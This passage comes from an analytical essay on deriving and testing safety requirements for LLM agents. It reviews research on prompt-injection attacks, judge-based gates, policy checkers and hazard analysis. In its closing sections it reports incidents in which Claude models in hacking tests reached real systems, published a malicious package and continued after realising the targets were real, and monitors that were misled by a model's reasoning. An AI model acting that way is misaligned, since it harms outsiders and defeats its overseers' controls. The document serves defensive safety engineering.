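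*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li) followed up with 21 scenarios in which an attacking model sees the agent's earlier responses and can change its approach, while the agent starts afresh each round. Attacks succeeded 0–1% of the time in the first round and 8.3–19.0% within 15 rounds. Much of that rise could come from repetition alone, since 15 independent tries with a 1% chance each would give a 14% chance of at least one success. The paper's other results are more useful to a tester. Three attacking models together found up to 2.4 times as many different successful attacks as the best one alone. The results also show that an average over scenarios can hide a weakness. Attacks had similar overall success rates against Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but in one scenario they succeeded 60% of the time against Opus and 7% against GPT-5.4.

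All 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke depend on how a model reacts to a text. *Only What You've Signed Up For* (Cardei, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a program to restrict the tool call itself. The method uses diffusion language models, which draft a whole output and revise it repeatedly. At each revision, the program forces tool names, recipients and similar fields to values that a policy allows for the user's task. No adaptive attack succeeded when the policy was correct. But a language model that chooses the policy from the user's request can choose wrongly, and an attacker then has to find a harmful call that the policy permits.

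### Judges that make mistakes

The network gate only has to look up a destination in a list, but other requirements, such as Ray's rule about personal data in emails, depend on a judge. Typically the judge gives each call a score, and the gate blocks calls that score above a threshold. A lower threshold misses fewer violations but blocks more harmless calls.

Ray shows that, for any given miss rate, the lowest possible rate of false blocks depends on the information available to the judge. Combining judges or adding rules on top of them cannot lower that limit without more information. More information can help if the judge is able to use it. Ray built 123 pairs of cases with identical actions and instructions, except that the instruction came from the user in one case and from a tool's output in the other. A judge that sees only the action can only guess which case is unauthorised. When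 the judges were also told the source, one with 7 billion parameters ranked the unauthorised case higher 96.7% of the time, but one with 3 billion did so only 56.1% of the time.

Ray's guarantee for thresholds set from known violations can be useless in practice. To keep the expected share of unsafe runs below 5% when each run has ten steps, the simplest method allows the judge to miss only 0.5% of violations at each step. Ray tested the method on single decisions, using 23 judges and 132 short instructions from AgentDojo, 35 of them malicious. Even with an allowed miss rate of 5%, the method set thresholds that made every judge block everything.

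The small sample seems to be the reason. Ray set each threshold on half of the malicious instructions, or 17 to 18 examples. With *m* examples, the method cannot guarantee a miss rate below 1/(*m* + 1), so a 5% target requires at least 19. With fewer, even a perfect judge would have had to block everything to meet that target. At a target of 10%, the judge Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of violations but blocked 78% of harmless instructions.

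Attackers weaken the guarantee further. If an attacker can raise the chance of a miss by *η* at each of *H* steps, the limit on unsafe runs rises from *δ* to *δ* + *Hη*. The short phrase about an administrator's approval raised misses by 20 to 60 percentage points for the eight judges it clearly affected. An increase of 20 points pushes the limit above 100% after five steps, so it no longer guarantees anything.

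### When blocking changes the run

A tester can count what a gate would have blocked in recorded runs without running the agent again, but can't see how the agent would have responded. The agent usually notices a block and does something else. After a blocked `ping`, a coding agent might tell the developer about the problem, or it might try `curl` and then the web-fetching tool.

Ray illustrates the point with two hypothetical two-step systems. Without a gate, they behave identically, and the judge is equally accurate on both. When the gate blocks the first step, one system stops safely and the other proposes another violation. The second system needs more blocking to stay safe, but nobody could learn this from recordings made without the gate.

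Ray also ran a real agent without a gate and with each of two gates, for 949 episodes per setting. A gate with a 3-billion-parameter judge cut successful attacks from 45 to 4 by blocking 78% of calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. A gate with a 7-billion-parameter judge blocked 12% of calls and hardly changed the share of tasks completed, but 30 attacks still succeeded, and the reduction from 45 was not statistically significant.

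In a separate comparison of 389 matched tasks, the stricter gate stopped 34 attacks that had succeeded without it, while 5 attacks succeeded only with the gate. The lighter gate stopped 29 attacks, while 22 succeeded only with it. Ray attributes the new successes to the agent's changed behaviour after a block. Repeating the runs without a gate would show how many such differences arise by chance.

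Ray calculated the best possible policy exactly in a simplified two-step model. To hold unsafe runs to 5%, a gate with memory of the whole episode needed about half as much blocking as one that applied the same threshold at every step (0.551 against 1.137 in the model's units). A gate that is stricter on the second attempt after a block than on the first can let more harmless calls through.

### NOMOS: written policies as checks on tool calls

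*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) turns a company's written policy into a gate that can block an agent's tool calls. A language model reads each clause and proposes rules, using a fixed list of conditions that a program can check. For example, the airline clause "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" becomes a rule that blocks the tool for changing flights when the booking is in basic economy. The gate uses no language model while the agent is running. It uses only facts from tool results and the user's messages, so it ignores any claim by the agent that the user has approved a payment.

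Many of the proposed rules could not have worked. For example, a shop's policy says that the agent must first authenticate the customer, and the model proposed blocking every tool until then, including the two that look the customer up. NOMOS checks for such mistakes by comparing each rule with the tool descriptions. It repaired or rejected 37% of the proposed rules for the airline and 13% for the shop. When Yu and colleagues switched these checks off in a separate trial, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 shop rules could not function.

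They tested the gate on simulated customer service for an airline and a shop, using τ²-bench, a public benchmark with its own policies. To avoid judging the gate by its own rules, they measured violations against a separate set of rules that they wrote by hand. The share of state-changing calls that broke policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the shop. The size of the drop depends partly on how one reads the policies. If a customer's single "yes" can cover several announced changes, the rate falls from 36.8% to 2.6% for the airline and from 13.6% to 5.3% for the shop. More than half of the shop's remaining violations concerned two clauses for which NOMOS had produced no rule.

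Some of the improvement for the airline comes from the agent making fewer changes, 116 with the gate compared with 353 without it. The gated agent still completed more tasks, 47.6% compared with 39.2%. This difference could be due to chance, but the gain was statistically significant when Yu and colleagues required success in two, three or four attempts at the same task. For the shop, the success rate hardly changed.

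The same airline rules worked with a second model, Llama-3.3-70B. Violations fell from 86.9% of changes to 7.1%, and task success rose from 22.8% to 46.8%. But the gated agent made only 28 changes in 250 runs, so at least 89 of its 117 successful runs changed nothing. In many of these tasks, the right response is evidently to refuse the customer's request. The result shows that the gate stops forbidden changes, but it provides much less evidence about whether a gated agent can still do a lot of permitted work.

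The attack tests give a better idea of that cost. Yu and colleagues wrote a one-page policy for each of AgentDojo's four groups of tasks and ran the agent with and without planted instructions:

| Tasks | Attack success, no gate | Attack success, gate | Ordinary tasks completed, no gate | Ordinary tasks completed, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% | 0.0% | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 70.5% | 0.0% | 90.5% | 14.3% |
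| Travel | 10.0% | 3.6% | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Office work | 7.3% | 0.0% | 87.5% | 65.0% |

The main rule behind these results is that the agent may act only on targets the user has named or, for payments, on accounts the user has dealt with before. On Slack, when a user asks the agent to summarise an article a colleague has posted, the gate blocks the link because it comes from a message the agent has read, as an attacker's link would. In banking, the gate refuses to pay a genuine bill if the account number appears only on the bill. How much legitimate work the gate blocks depends on how much of that work involves things the agent finds by reading, and for a chat assistant it blocks too much to be practical.

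The zero for banking comes from 288 attack runs. Even if these runs were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1% by the 3/*n* rule, and they cover only 16 tasks and nine attacker goals. The gate's log is stronger evidence. In 122 runs, the agent tried to send money to the attacker's account or set a password the attacker chose, and the gate refused every time, as its rules require. But in eight runs, the agent responded to an injection by paying someone the user had paid before, which the rules allow.

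With Llama, attack success in banking also fell to zero. On Slack, AgentDojo recorded a 10.5% success rate because its test for the attacker's goal in those runs counts attempted calls, even though the gate had blocked every harmful one. A tester who writes a contract also has to choose whether to count attempts or effects. Checking only the attacker's stated goal can also miss harm. In nine office runs that AgentDojo counted as failed attacks, the agent still deleted the user's emails or files on the attacker's instructions.

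Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the policies and the attacks may have been tailored to each other. They wrote the AgentDojo policies themselves, revised the banking policy after looking at ordinary runs, and designed some of the conditions and checks with the other three groups of tasks in mind. They respond by pointing to the airline and shop tests, whose policies they did not write, but those tests contain no planted attacks and so address the concern only for an agent's own mistakes.

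Yu and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack on the banking tasks, which used false claims that the user had approved the payment or already knew the payee. None of its 144 runs reached the attacker's goal, but seven diverted a payment to a known payee. Nasr and colleagues' results suggest that attacks designed by the defenders themselves are not very reliable tests. Yu and colleagues also describe an attack that AgentDojo cannot test, in which the attacker first sends the user a small payment to appear in the transaction history as a known account.

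NOMOS also illustrates Ray's warning about recorded runs. Yu and colleagues replayed their rules over successful runs of the ungated agent to find rules that block legitimate work. In the telephone company runs, this exposed a bad rule that refused 47 of 49 payment requests. But the airline rules also refused five of six bookings and 31 of 43 flight changes in the replay, which would suggest that they made the agent useless. In live runs, the agent could respond to a refusal by asking the customer to confirm again, and it completed at least as many tasks as the ungated agent.

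### VIGIL: checking the whole trace

Some requirements link steps that are far apart. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that processes video from a car and must validate its estimate of the camera's motion before using it in a later step. The agent validated only the final output, so each call looked correct on its own. To catch this, a checker has to track the estimate across calls and detect that it was used without having been validated.

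VIGIL works with skills, packages of instructions and scripts that an agent can load. A language model translates a skill's written rules into formal statements about the order of events and the values passed between them. A solver, a program that checks whether logical conditions can all be true, then compares these statements with the trace and identifies the call at fault. The solver takes about a quarter of a second per trace. The translation takes about four seconds, but a company could store and reuse it.

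On 152 recorded runs, VIGIL caught 69 of 72 violations and raised 8 false alarms on 80 harmless runs. A language model that read the whole trace caught 48, with 5 false alarms. AgentSpec and Progent, which decide on each call as it comes, caught 34 and 40. On recorded AgentDojo runs, where a single call is usually enough to reveal the violation, VIGIL and the language model did about equally well.

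These runs somewhat favour a trace checker, because Li and colleagues kept a run as a violation only if they could identify the broken rule and the responsible steps in the trace, and they discarded unclear cases. Even so, VIGIL missed a run in which a script created an unencrypted archive and deleted the original without the required check, because these steps all happened inside the script. One of the false alarms came from the translation, which dropped the word "bulk" from a rule about bulk changes to a calendar, so VIGIL flagged an agent for moving a single appointment.

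The translation may also be open to attack, because the model that drafts the statements receives samples of text from the run, some of which an attacker could have written. VIGIL checks that each statement uses only actions and values that occur in the trace, but a statement can pass this check and still have the wrong meaning, as the loss of "bulk" shows.

Li and colleagues then applied VIGIL to 216 runs of published skills from companies such as NVIDIA and Databricks. It raised 44 alerts, 34 of which they confirmed as violations. In one, a Databricks skill required the agent to stop if a program was missing or out of date, but the agent continued after the version check failed. For safety, Li and colleagues replaced outside programs with stand-ins that only logged the calls. The study therefore shows which calls VIGIL would have blocked, but not what the agents would have tried next.

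The missed archive matters most for the DNS requirement. If a developer's test script looks up a hostname that contains the key, VIGIL's trace shows only the command that started the script. To test this requirement with a trace checker, the company would first have to record file access and network traffic from inside such scripts as separate events.

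## What derived requirements miss

An agent can pass every test of its requirements and still cause a loss that no requirement covers. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes verification as checking whether engineers built the system right, and validation as checking whether they built the right system. Replayed attacks, adaptive attackers and gates are mostly used for verification. Validation is harder because nobody has a list of the missing requirements. To find them before an incident exposes them, a company can have a second team or a language model examine the same system, or analyze it with a different method.

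### A wargame over a drone swarm

*Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026) describes an exercise by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute in which one team defended a system on paper and another attacked it. The system is a swarm of drones that watches the perimeter of a military base. A single operator tells an LLM agent what the swarm should do, and the agent works through a tool server. A flight control system steers the drones, and a computer vision model reports what it detects in the sensor data.

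The defenders applied STPA-Sec to the design, while the attackers used a modified form because they knew the system only from the outside. The attackers chose the losses they wanted to cause and inferred what any system of this kind must do, such as plan a mission, avoid obstacles and recognise things worth reporting. They used these responsibilities to derive unsafe control actions and then attacks, and prioritised attacks that would work on many designs. The real design had all five of the responsibilities they inferred.

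Both teams listed the same four losses: injury or death, lost equipment, a failed mission and leaked information, though the defenders put lives first and the attackers put information first. Their hazards also matched, except that the defenders left out a drone becoming uncontrollable, one of the most basic drone hazards. The attackers' ideas included jamming radio signals and draining a drone's battery, either of which could presumably make a drone uncontrollable.

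The attackers came up with 21 attacks. Of these, 20 were relevant to the defenders' system, 11 were ones the defenders had not anticipated, and 10 were at least partly successful. Walsh and colleagues work through three that aim at the same unsafe control action, in which a drone raises no alert although an unidentified person is present:

- The attackers disguise their soldiers as friendly forces. This fails, because the defenders had planned to identify friendly forces with AprilTags, printed markers that a camera can read.
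- The attackers wear patterns designed to make the vision model overlook them. The defenders had considered training the model on such patterns and processing the images first, but only a practical test could show whether that works.
- The attackers create ambiguous signals away from the real intrusion. The drone automatically investigates anything ambiguous, so it leaves its route. The defenders had no answer, and the attack succeeds.

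The defenders had listed the hazard behind the successful attack, that the system does not detect hostile activity. They missed the attack itself in the last step of the method, the search for scenarios. At every moment the drone does what its designers wanted, so it would pass a test of whether it investigates ambiguous signals.

This was one exercise, and the teams settled the outcomes by argument without flying any drones. Both sides used versions of the same method, so both may have missed whatever it tends to hide. No group worked without the method for comparison. Walsh and colleagues conclude that STPA-Sec helps defenders anticipate attacks, but experienced engineers might also have anticipated ten of the 21 without it. Walsh and colleagues also conclude that it makes attackers look at the whole system. Only two of the twenty attacks they name, prompt injection through the physical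 surroundings and poisoning the agent's memory, directly target the language model. That fits the conclusion, but again there is no comparison group. The exercise is better evidence for the more modest claim that a team can follow the method properly and still overlook about half of what a second team finds.

### FMEA and STPA on the same system

A few researchers have compared the methods directly, though on cars, trains and aircraft and not on LLM agents.

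Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, divided 21 students into three groups of seven. Each group used STPA, FMEA and fault tree analysis, which starts from an accident and works back through the combinations of events that could cause it. Each group applied a different method to each of three systems: train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system. The students had little experience of safety analysis and got two hours of training per method.

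| Method | Share of software safety requirements | Share of requirement types | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 0.44 | 0.70 | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 0.33 | 0.60 | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree analysis | 0.23 | 0.30 | 88 minutes |

STPA did best, and the differences in the number of requirements and the time were statistically significant. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first column recall, which normally means the share of all true answers that somebody found. But nobody knew the full set of requirements, so they divided by the total that the three methods had produced. The shares add up to exactly 1, which would happen if no two groups ever wrote down the same requirement or, more plausibly, if the total included duplicates. Either way, the column shows how much each group wrote. The types of requirement are a fairer measure, and there STPA's lead over FMEA is small. STPA also took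 nearly all of the two hours available, so its groups may have run out of time.

Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, applied FMEA to a system that warns a driver of a collision and then brakes automatically, and compared the hazards with those from an earlier STPA of the same system. They report 13 hazards in common, nine that only STPA found and eight that only FMEA found. In their matching table, however, 11 of STPA's 22 hazards have no counterpart in the FMEA, and two others each correspond to two FMEA entries.

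STPA and FMEA produced hazard lists of similar length but less similar content, so Sulaman and colleagues' conclusion that the methods give similar results is only partly true. STPA described the causes in more detail, particularly where components communicate. But FMEA found eight hazards that STPA missed, which is hard to reconcile with the STPA Handbook's claim that STPA found everything the older methods did. Neither analysis found a hazard caused by human error. Sulaman and colleagues suggest this is because the system involves little human input, although it warns a driver.

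The overlap allows a rough estimate of how many hazards both analyses missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in a second. FMEA found 11 of STPA's 22 hazards, or half. If it also found half of all hazards, its 19 hazards (counting each of the two pairs once) imply a total of about 38. The two analyses together found 30, so about eight would remain. The true number is probably higher, because hazards that are obvious to one analyst tend to be obvious to the next, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate.

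*A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* also favours STPA, this time over functional hazard analysis. On the whole, STPA seems to have an advantage for systems with a lot of software, though a smaller one than its inventor claims, and a team that has the resources to use both methods would learn something from each. It is uncertain how far this carries over to agents, because an agent with a shell can put together commands that nobody listed, unlike a car's brake controller, which has a fixed set.

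The comparisons also provide little evidence of whether two analysts using the same method would agree. There is a hint in the wargame, where the two teams agreed fully on losses, almost fully on hazards and only about half the time on attacks. Agreement fell as the analysis became more specific, and requirements are derived from the more specific parts.

### Language models as analysts

A second opinion costs much less from a language model. The tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* is meant to stop the model from skipping parts of the analysis. The model proposes the losses, the hazards and the control diagram. An ordinary program then creates four slots for every control action in the diagram, one for each way an action can be unsafe. The model must fill each slot or explain why it does not apply. However, if the model leaves a control action out of the diagram, the program creates no slots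 for it.

The number of unsafe control actions listed depends heavily on which model does the analysis. Given the same descriptions of an emergency brake, an infusion pump and a landing system for drones, Claude Sonnet 4 produced an average of 183 unsafe control actions per system and GPT-4o produced 45. Three other models fell in between. Repeated runs of the same model gave similar counts, so a team that checks its analysis by running it again will probably be reassured, even if another model would have listed several times as many. A longer list is not necessarily better, and Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o are both old by now.

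Newer models did better when the tool analysed its own design. The paper sets out 21 principles for how such a tool should write an analysis and eight for how people should govern it, such as logging every call to a model. A keyword search showed which of these appeared in the analysis. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 together covered 18 of the 21 writing principles and all eight governance principles. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini together covered 12 of the writing principles and three of the governance principles.

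These scores call for caution because the models had all 29 principles in their instructions. A model could score well by finding a hazard or by repeating what it was told. Repetition can't fully explain the scores, since the weaker pair averaged 4.7 of the eight principles over three runs without any instructions and only 3.0 with the full set. But that result mainly suggests that the keyword search is a noisy measure. In an earlier trial, coverage seemed to rise with stronger instructions, but the effect disappeared when the researchers repeated the trial with fixed settings.

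No safety engineer has scored these analyses, so nobody knows what a competent person would have added. Even comparing two lists is difficult, because matching entries by shared words instead of by meaning lowered the measured agreement between models by 43 to 61 percentage points.

The tool's results also depended on how much detail it was given. The researchers described the same design in 66, 227 and 490 words, without adding any components to the longest version, and the analyses covered four, three and eight of the governance principles, respectively. The shortest description left out the part of the tool that compares different models' answers, and its analysis missed the corresponding principle. If someone asked a model to analyse Claude Code and described the shell only as a program that runs commands, the analysis might never mention name lookups.

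For now, a language model seems most useful for adding to a list that people then cut down. Using two or three models from different companies would be better than running one model repeatedly. It would also be better to give them the design documents than a summary by the person whose blind spots they are meant to catch.

### Told there was no internet

Incidents also provide evidence of missing requirements. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) concerns tests of how well Claude models can hack. In each test, the model had to break into a machine at a made-up company and retrieve a hidden piece of text, called the flag. An outside firm, Irregular, had built the test environments. The prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet open, and neither Anthropic nor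 Irregular knew.

Anthropic's fuller assessment of September 2026 covers four incidents, each with a different model:

- Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target, downloaded data about its users and deleted an account.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used a password from one of them to get into a security company's database.
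- An internal research model broke into a company's application, then realised that the target was real and stopped.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to end the exercise, but the command for doing so did not work. It went on to break into a stranger's machine.

The formula that connects assumptions and specification to a requirement shows what went wrong. The wording here is a reconstruction:

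- Requirement: the exercise harms no system outside it.
- Specification: the test software lets the model attack any machine it can reach and records whether it finds the flag.
- Assumption: the model can reach only machines built for the exercise.

The software matched this specification in every run, so a tester comparing the two would have found no fault, yet the requirement still failed. Getting out took no particular skill. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) contrasts this with the case of OpenAI's models, which had exploited an unknown flaw to get online. The run with Claude Opus 4.6 also relied on the false assumptions that the task could be solved and that the model could stop.

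A model that reaches a real system may not back off, even when it has evidence that the system is real. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, because the models had said they were in a simulation, but it withdrew that explanation in September. Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown each tool result on its own, classified 79% of the results as coming from real systems. In the actual run, the model had clearly acknowledged this about 1% of the time. When researchers added signs that the internet was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged it more often but usually continued. It abandoned its route to PyPI only after the output included an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet.

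Instructions about scope also became less effective after a few turns. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when the last thing it had read was a reminder to touch only the systems named in the task, but in only 40% when three of its own turns followed the reminder. So an assumption like "the model stays within the exercise if we tell it to" may hold at the start of a run and fail a few steps later. This is another reason to treat the model as part of the environment and enforce the rule in software around it.

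### Checking an assumption while the system runs

A company that relies on an assumption can check it repeatedly. The check has to measure the fact itself, independently of what anyone believes about it.

One of Anthropic's own monitors, a language model that reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the PyPI incident. It had read the model's reasoning, which described the internet as simulated, and treated that as true. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the messages, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about half of the actions. Removing the reasoning doesn't always help, though. In the incident with the internal research model, the monitor raised an alarm only because the model had written about the harm it caused. A program that tries to open an outside website from inside the test environment avoids both problems, because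 its result depends only on whether the connection succeeds.

Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks its partners to verify before every evaluation that the environment is sealed, and to confirm that the task can be solved. The model under test must also try to escape before the evaluation starts, under close supervision and without internet access. In Anthropic's own environments, a monitor blocks any unexpected internet access it detects during the run, ends the task and alerts a person.

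Partners should also phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as facts, such as "you do not have internet access". If the connection turns out to be open, the factual statement becomes false and gives the model a reason to think that whatever it finds is fake. The instruction still applies in that case, but it works only if the model obeys, so it can only supplement the check on the network.

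The requirement derived from the DNS leak rests on four assumptions, and a company could check them in a similar way:

| Assumption | Possible check | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Every secret is in a file on the secrets list | Scan other files and environment variables for text that looks like a key | The scan finds one |
| All traffic from the agent's tools passes through the network gate | Record traffic outside the machine and compare it with the gate's log | A connection or name lookup is missing from the log |
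| Listed destinations do not reveal what they receive | Review what each site shows to the public, such as download counts | An outsider can see a trace of the agent's visit |
| The agent cannot change the lists or the gate | Compare them with a protected copy before and after each session | They differ |

The check on traffic would have exposed the DNS leak on a machine with such a gate, even if nobody had thought of `ping`. The check on destinations is the weakest, because it depends on someone recognising that a download counter can be used to send a message. Each check also needs a decision about what happens when it fails. If a failed check only writes to a log, the agent will keep running under a requirement that is no longer justified.

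### Losses that nobody listed

All this helps with assumptions that somebody wrote down. Critics of hazard analysis object that it is valid only within the scope its analysts set. Kroll and colleagues, who favour system-level analysis, warn that people can easily assume fewer behaviours than the real system is capable of. They also think that much AI safety work consists of rituals whose effect on safety nobody has checked, and a large set of derived requirements could become another.

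The analysis of the DNS leak is open to this objection because both of its losses concern only the developer. Suppose a coding agent did what Mythos 5 did and uploaded a malicious package to PyPI. No secret would leave the developer's machine, and if the agent had not yet opened a file on the secrets list, the network gate would allow the upload. The agent would meet its requirement while attacking outsiders. A loss covering outsiders is easy to add, but only if the analyst thinks to include them.

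Testing has the same weakness. Anthropic's pre-release model audits had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. They had never included a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real and had no solution within the permitted scope. The company has since added such exercises and says other gaps are likely to remain.

So the objection is right, but it applies to red teams, audits and learned rules as much as to STPA. An analyst who works from losses at least writes them down, so a reader can see that strangers are missing, which a list of blocked attacks would not show. Companies commonly report that "we found no unsafe control action without a constraint", but they should not present this as a statement about the agent, because it describes the analysts' own list.

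Analysts also can't solve the problem by making the scope of the analysis as broad as possible, as the 1,159 hazards for the hiking app showed. Asking one outsider who would be hurt if the agent went wrong is probably more productive than asking a model for another thousand hazards.

### Catalogues as a check for gaps

A team can also use published catalogues to look for requirements it has missed. Some list threats, such as MITRE ATLAS and the Agentic Security Initiative's catalogue from OWASP, a software security foundation. Others list requirements, such as OWASP's AI Security Verification Standard and the European standard ETSI EN 304 223. For each entry, the team can record which of its own constraints deals with it, or why it does not apply. An entry with neither is a possible gap.

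A catalogue would very likely have helped the defenders in the wargame find the hazard they missed, loss of control, since any general list for drones would include it. It would have helped less against the decoy signals, which worked because of a rule specific to these drones. Catalogues cover problems that many systems share, and finding the rest requires analysing the particular system. It therefore seems better to consult the catalogue after the analysis, because a team that starts with the catalogue may stop when it reaches the end of the list.

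A threat can also appear in a catalogue without anyone having tested it. Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, reviewed 66 studies and looked more closely at 22 that included attacks on real agents and had published code, prompts or data. Researchers had described a much wider range of threats than they had tested. Most of the experiments attacked the model's instructions and reasoning, its memory or its tools, usually with a single agent. Attacks that last a long time, involve many agents or exploit the relationship between the agent and its user received less attention. Baek and colleagues note that this pattern describes the studies they selected, and that work outside their selection may have covered these attacks. Still, a team that finds an entry about agents deceiving one another, for example, may have to design its own test.

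A requirement copied from a catalogue also comes without the assumptions that make it sufficient for a particular agent. "Restrict outgoing connections" is good advice, but there were ways around Claude Code's list of approved hosts. The team still has to work out what the restriction depends on in its own system.

### When to analyse again

An analysis also goes out of date. Kroll and colleagues give the example of the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem was safe because it had performed well in a military tanker. The subsystem differed in important ways in the passenger aircraft, nobody explained the differences to the pilots, and fatal accidents followed. The evidence may have been sound for the tanker, but it did not show that the subsystem was safe in the passenger aircraft.

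The model is the part of an agent that changes most often. Anthropic built simulated hacking exercises with no permitted solution and counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as planting a malicious package or breaking into an outsider's system. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 22% of runs, Claude Opus 4.8 in 39% and Claude Mythos 5 in 82%. Two later models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. The exact figures mean little, because the program running the exercises tried to provoke bad behaviour, and models that said they were in a simulation were correct. But the differences are large and don't follow a steady trend, so a team can't assume that a newer model is safer or even similar.

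Ordinary tests may not reveal such a change in time. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with some exercises that reward a model for stopping at a legitimate obstacle. It released the version without those exercises because that version scored only slightly worse on the alignment tests of the time and employees found it more usable. The company now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake.

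A stronger model can also make an assumption false without behaving any worse. Whether the agent "cannot" change the lists or the gate depends on the agent's abilities as well as on the gate. The sealed environment that OpenAI's models escaped may well have held their predecessors. Anthropic similarly concluded from its own incidents that a test range of fictional companies, though it looks harmless, can become dangerous once the model inside is capable enough. Anthropic now asks that each new model first try to break out, which tests the assumption against that model's abilities.

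A new tool, such as Claude Code's web-fetching tool, adds an arrow to the control diagram, and the analyst has to ask where the tool can send data and whose text it can bring in. A new permission often leaves the diagram unchanged but allows an existing command in a new context. An agent that is allowed to read a calendar can embarrass its user only through some other tool. If it is also allowed to send email without asking, the analyst has to go through the four headings again for the email command.

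Incidents at other organisations are also a reason to reopen an analysis. OpenAI disclosed its models' escape on 21 July 2026. Anthropic began reviewing its own tests two days later and by the following day had identified three incidents, the earliest from April. Neither of the two affected organisations it had reached by the end of July had noticed anything. The quick search missed some transcripts, and a fourth incident, from January, came to light only in August.

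Companies release new models every few weeks, so repeating the full analysis each time would be unrealistic. A team can limit the work by noting beside each assumption which changes could make it false. With a new model, the team would recheck whether the agent can change the gate, and with a new tool, whether all traffic still passes through it. The team also needs to review the list of losses when the agent gets new users or a new kind of work, because those bring in people whom the first analysis had no reason to consider.
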